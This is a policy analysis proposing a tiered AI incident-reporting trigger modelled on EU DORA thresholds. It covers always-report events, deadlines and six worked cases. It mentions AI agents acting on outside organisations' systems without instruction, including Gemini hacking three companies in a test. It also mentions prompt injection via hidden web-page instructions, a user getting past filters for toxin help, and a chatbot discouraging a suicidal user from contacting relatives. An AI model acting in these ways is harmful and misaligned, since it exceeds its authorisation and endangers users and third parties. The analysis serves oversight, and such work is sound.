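Near misses are probably too numerous for a general duty to report them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the developer had ten harmful incidents a year, it could have 3,000 near misses, and reporting them all at $10,000 each would cost $30 million. But a purely voluntary channel may attract few companies. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting scheme, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim also doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, partly because competition discourages developers from sharing information. The regulator in the example therefore requires reports of a few named types of near miss and accepts voluntary reports of the rest.

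Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may describe what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety engineer. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. They also warn that firms worried about lawsuits may keep fewer records. A safe harbour without a duty to preserve data could therefore protect reports that nobody can check. GovAI recommends both measures, and the regulator should adopt them together.

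### The always-report list

An event belongs on the list if it is grave, rarely has an innocent explanation, and is visible to the developer. The regulator's list has five entries, in the spirit of the WHO's listed diseases and the European Medicines Agency's designated medical events:

- someone copies the model's weights without permission
- an agent acts on an outside organisation's systems without its operator's instruction
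- the model gives a user help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon beyond a level that the developer filed in advance
- the model gives a suicidal user instructions for killing themselves
- the model produces sexual images of children

None of these entries requires proof of harm, and reasonable suspicion is enough. But under the state laws, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to a death or injury.

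The second entry adapts the federal definition of a control incident in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). That definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The exclusion helps investigators sort incidents by cause later, but on the first day they may not know whether someone hijacked the agent, so the list includes the action either way.

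The entry would cover the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki and the visa forms. It would also cover an incident that Fischer and Presta describe, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In such cases, both the lab and the developer should have to report, since each might assume the other had.

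### How EU financial rules define a major incident

Most events are not on the list, and the regulator needs numerical thresholds for those. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a good model. Since January 2025 it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures and cyberattacks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the criteria for what counts as major.

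An incident can be major only if it affected a critical service. ESMA's *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024) explains that, after a public consultation, the supervisors drafting the rules made this condition mandatory to simplify the test. They also adjusted the client thresholds to reduce the reporting burden.

If a critical service was affected, a malicious break-in that may lead to data losses is enough to make the incident major. Any other incident must meet at least two of these six thresholds:

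| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions; or more than 30% of the financial firms that deal with it through the service |
| Time | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than two |
| Countries | An impact in two or more member states |
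| Data | A loss, alteration or exposure of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Money | Costs and losses to the firm above €100,000 |
| Reputation | Press coverage, repeated complaints, or a likely loss of clients or breach of regulatory requirements |

Requiring two thresholds filters out events that are bad in only one way, but the percentages can produce odd results. A savings bank must report a three-hour failure of an app with 800 users, because the failure affected all of the app's clients and lasted more than two hours. A bank with 20 million clients may not have to report a 90-minute failure that affects 90,000 of them in one country. The percentages measure how serious an incident is for the firm, which suits a law about the resilience of firms.

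DORA also has a voluntary level, at which firms may report a significant cyber threat that has not caused a major incident but is likely to materialise and could do serious damage. Its treatment of near misses therefore follows the pattern that Wei and Heim found in other industries.

### What the first year of reports showed

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and markets, counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025. That is 0.18 per firm, a modest burden. Most incidents qualified as major because of their duration or the number of clients and transactions affected.

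Many of the reported incidents did little visible damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and about half had reported costs of zero or under €1,000. The authorities conclude that firms detected and contained most incidents quickly. Low thresholds for small firms could also explain the pattern, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation matters more. The cost figures are also doubtful. Staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost, so the authorities suspect that some firms reported zero by mistake.

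The first year also produced a lot of bad data. About 7% of submissions failed basic checks. Some firms entered dates in a field meant for sums of money, and one entity applied the criteria differently for so long that it inflated the total for its whole sector. The firms had a detailed rulebook, and many had been reporting under an earlier law since 2018, so AI developers would probably do worse at first.

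Shared suppliers also inflated the total. An outage of the eurozone's central payment system in February and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April each led many firms to report the same event. Suppliers or other outside organisations caused 29% of the year's incidents. DORA allows a supplier, under certain conditions, to file one report for all the firms affected. An AI rule needs the same option, because a fault in one model can affect hundreds of companies.

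### The middle level for AI

If the regulator copied DORA's numbers, the developer would report far too much. It has 100 million users around the world, so almost any fault would exceed the thresholds of 100,000 clients and two countries within minutes.

The example's regulator keeps the structure and changes the contents. In place of a critical service, it asks whether something the model produced or did harmed people's health, money, privacy or legal rights, or whether the model's failure stopped an essential service such as an emergency line. If so, a death or hospital admission is enough to make the incident major when the logs give reason to suspect that the model contributed. Any other incident must meet two of these four measures:

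- **People:** more than 20 people suffered harm to their health or legal rights, or more than 1,000 suffered harm to their money or privacy.
- **Time:** the fault lasted more than 24 hours.
- **Spread:** the fault affected at least five companies that build on the model.
- **Money:** the people affected lost more than $100,000 in total.

The threshold for people affected is 50 times higher for privacy harm than for health harm because less is at stake. It is a number of people rather than a percentage because the regulator is concerned with the public, not the firm. For the same reason, the financial threshold is based on the victims' losses, whereas DORA's is based on the firm's own. The regulator leaves out press coverage because a report triggered by news stories would arrive after the public already knows.

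These criteria work for faults that begin at some point and can be fixed. But any chatbot gives some bad medical advice every day, and this ordinary level would always meet the people and time measures. The regulator handles this with tolerance monitoring, which makes only an abnormal rise reportable.

### Adding up small events and summarising the rest

DORA treats recurring incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt. The regulator adopts this rule almost unchanged. It also requires companies that build on the model to tell the developer about faults they notice, so that the developer can include them in its count.

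If a fault starts the day after a monthly check, the developer may take a month to connect the cases. That delay is acceptable for small harms, and anything on the always-report list goes to the regulator without waiting for a pattern.

Everything else goes into a quarterly summary, which gives the number of events that met only one measure, near misses by type, complaints by product, and the current level of any harm under tolerance monitoring. The regulator has to specify these contents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, a company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it badly. They also cite METR's argument that regular reports save time and remove the pressure to rush assessments before a release.

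### Deadlines and detail

Proposed reporting deadlines differ widely. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, would give developers at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to report it, so that a government agency can coordinate emergency containment. Arnold and Llerena think reports of many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could wait longer while the company concentrates on fixing the problem.

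The case for a 24-hour limit depends on whether anyone could use the report on the first day. After a theft of model weights, police could start tracing the thieves and other developers could look for the same intruder. A report of a biased hiring tool would change little overnight. A 24-hour limit would have made little difference after the Hugging Face breach in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after linking its models to the attack. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone understood what the agents were doing.

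Ortega's definition of an incident is more interesting than the deadline. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident. This would cover near misses and dangers that no list had anticipated. But the developer writes the claims, and could make them vague enough that few events would weaken them. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would have missed the July breach, most of which came from an unreleased model.

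DORA requires reports in three stages. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (European Commission, 2025) requires a firm to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one, with the root cause and costs, within a month. A firm can also report that it has reclassified an incident as not major, which makes it less risky to report on suspicion.

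The DORA timetable lets a slow firm still report on time, because if a firm takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident, its first notice is due four hours after it does so. The regulator in the example closes this gap by treating as major any event that the developer hasn't classified within 48 hours.

The complete trigger looks like this:

| Level | What puts an event there | First report | Detail |
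|---|---|---|---|
| Always report | One of five listed events, on reasonable suspicion | 24 hours after anyone in the company learns of it | A few lines, then a full account with logs within 30 days |
| Major incident | A death or hospital admission with support in the logs, or two of the four measures | 5 days for a death or hospital admission, 15 days otherwise | A short form, then the root cause within 60 days |
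| Summary | Everything else the company records | Every three months | Counts by type |
| Voluntary | Any other near miss or concern | No deadline | Whatever the company wants to share, with protection from penalties |

### Who may change the numbers

The numbers in the table are guesses, and some will turn out to be wrong. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency narrow powers to refine the scope of reporting, because some events become less informative once everyone understands them. Similarly, DORA names the criteria, and the Commission sets the thresholds in a separate regulation that the financial supervisors draft.

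In the example, the legislature fixes the purpose and the levels. The regulator can change any number once a year, after testing the new one on the past year's reports and publishing the results. It can add an event to the always-report list immediately, but the addition expires after a year unless the legislature confirms it. Only the legislature can remove entries from the list, because companies will lobby hardest against them.

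A fixed calendar stops a company from asking for a higher threshold while its own incident is under review. The regulator must also review the trigger within 30 days of learning of a serious event from the press. Early choices tend to last, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out SB 53, includes the triage of incident information among those that will shape the state's approach for years.

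### Six events

The table shows what the developer must do about six invented events.

| Event | Why it counts | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody has used them yet | On the list | 24 hours |
| A user gets past the filters and obtains help with a toxin beyond the filed level, with no known harm | On the list | 24 hours |
| A user who had discussed suicide with the chatbot for weeks dies | A death, with support in the logs | 5 days |
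| A fault shows 5,000 users' chat titles to strangers, one user at a time, over 19 days | One cause, more than 1,000 people, more than 24 hours | 15 days |
| A hiring tool built on the model wrongly rejects 12 older applicants at each of ten employers over four months | One cause, more than 20 people, more than 24 hours | 15 days |
| The chatbot goes down for 90 minutes | It doesn't, because no essential service stopped | Quarterly summary |

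The suicide is the hardest to classify. Suppose the family's lawyer writes to the developer, and the logs show that the chatbot discouraged the user from talking to relatives. That is enough to suspect a link, so the developer has five days from the letter to report the death. If the logs contained instructions for suicide, the case would be on the list and the report would be due within 24 hours. If the user had only asked for help with tax forms, the death would appear as a complaint in the summary.

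Each privacy leak affected one person and would not have qualified alone. The 15 days start when the developer finds the common cause at its monthly check. The example's regulator follows DORA and measures duration from when the incident began, using system logs if the firm noticed it late. The developer therefore cannot count only the 20 hours between discovery and repair, which would leave only one measure met.

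In the hiring case, no employer saw more than 12 wrong rejections, which is below the threshold of 20. The company that sells the tool can see all 120 and must tell the developer. Either the seller or the developer then files a single report for all ten employers.

The outage shows why the regulator didn't copy DORA's thresholds. It lasted only 90 minutes, but it affected more than 100,000 clients in several countries, so it would be a major incident under DORA if it had affected a critical service.

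### The same events under one bar of 50 casualties

With a single threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the developer would report none of the six events, which together caused one death. Lowering the threshold to one casualty would add only the suicide, because the other five events physically hurt nobody.

The single threshold is easy for a duty officer to learn and would let most companies go for years without filing a report. But an authority would probably find out without a report that an AI system had killed 50 people. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law covering only massive damage or loss of life gives the government little information it wouldn't already have.

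The weighted trigger misses some cases too. If bad dietary advice made 15 people ill over two weeks and none went to hospital, the case would meet only the time measure, and the regulator would see it as a single count in a quarterly summary.

### What the extra levels cost

Suppose 15 developers each file four reports from the list, 30 major-incident reports and four summaries a year. That makes 570 documents, or about 11 a week. An office that can read three a week could read all 60 list reports and all 60 summaries, but only 36 of the 450 major-incident reports. The regulator would have to hire more staff or raise the middle thresholds, though it could still use the levels to decide what to read first.

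A new AI rule would give companies another set of deadlines to meet. Chatzitheodorou, in *Four clocks, one incident*, explains that since September 2026 one incident in the EU can start four notification deadlines, under laws on product security, network security, personal data and medical devices. Authorities may treat the first filing as the official record and assess every later one against it, which gives companies a reason to be cautious and put very little in the first notice. In the US, Wei and Heim count at least 45 cyber-incident reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. The new rule would add less to this burden if the regulator accepted copies of reports written for other authorities and treated every first notice as provisional.

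Each extra measure also gives a company another point to dispute. An event that meets exactly two measures stops being reportable if the company successfully disputes one, as the developer might try to do with the duration of the privacy leak. The regulator can choose files to audit from the quarterly count of events that met only one measure.

A regulator can limit these burdens by removing measures that make no difference. In the six invented events, the measures for spread and money never changed the outcome. Six events are too few to justify dropping those measures, but the regulator should drop them if a year of real reports shows the same result.
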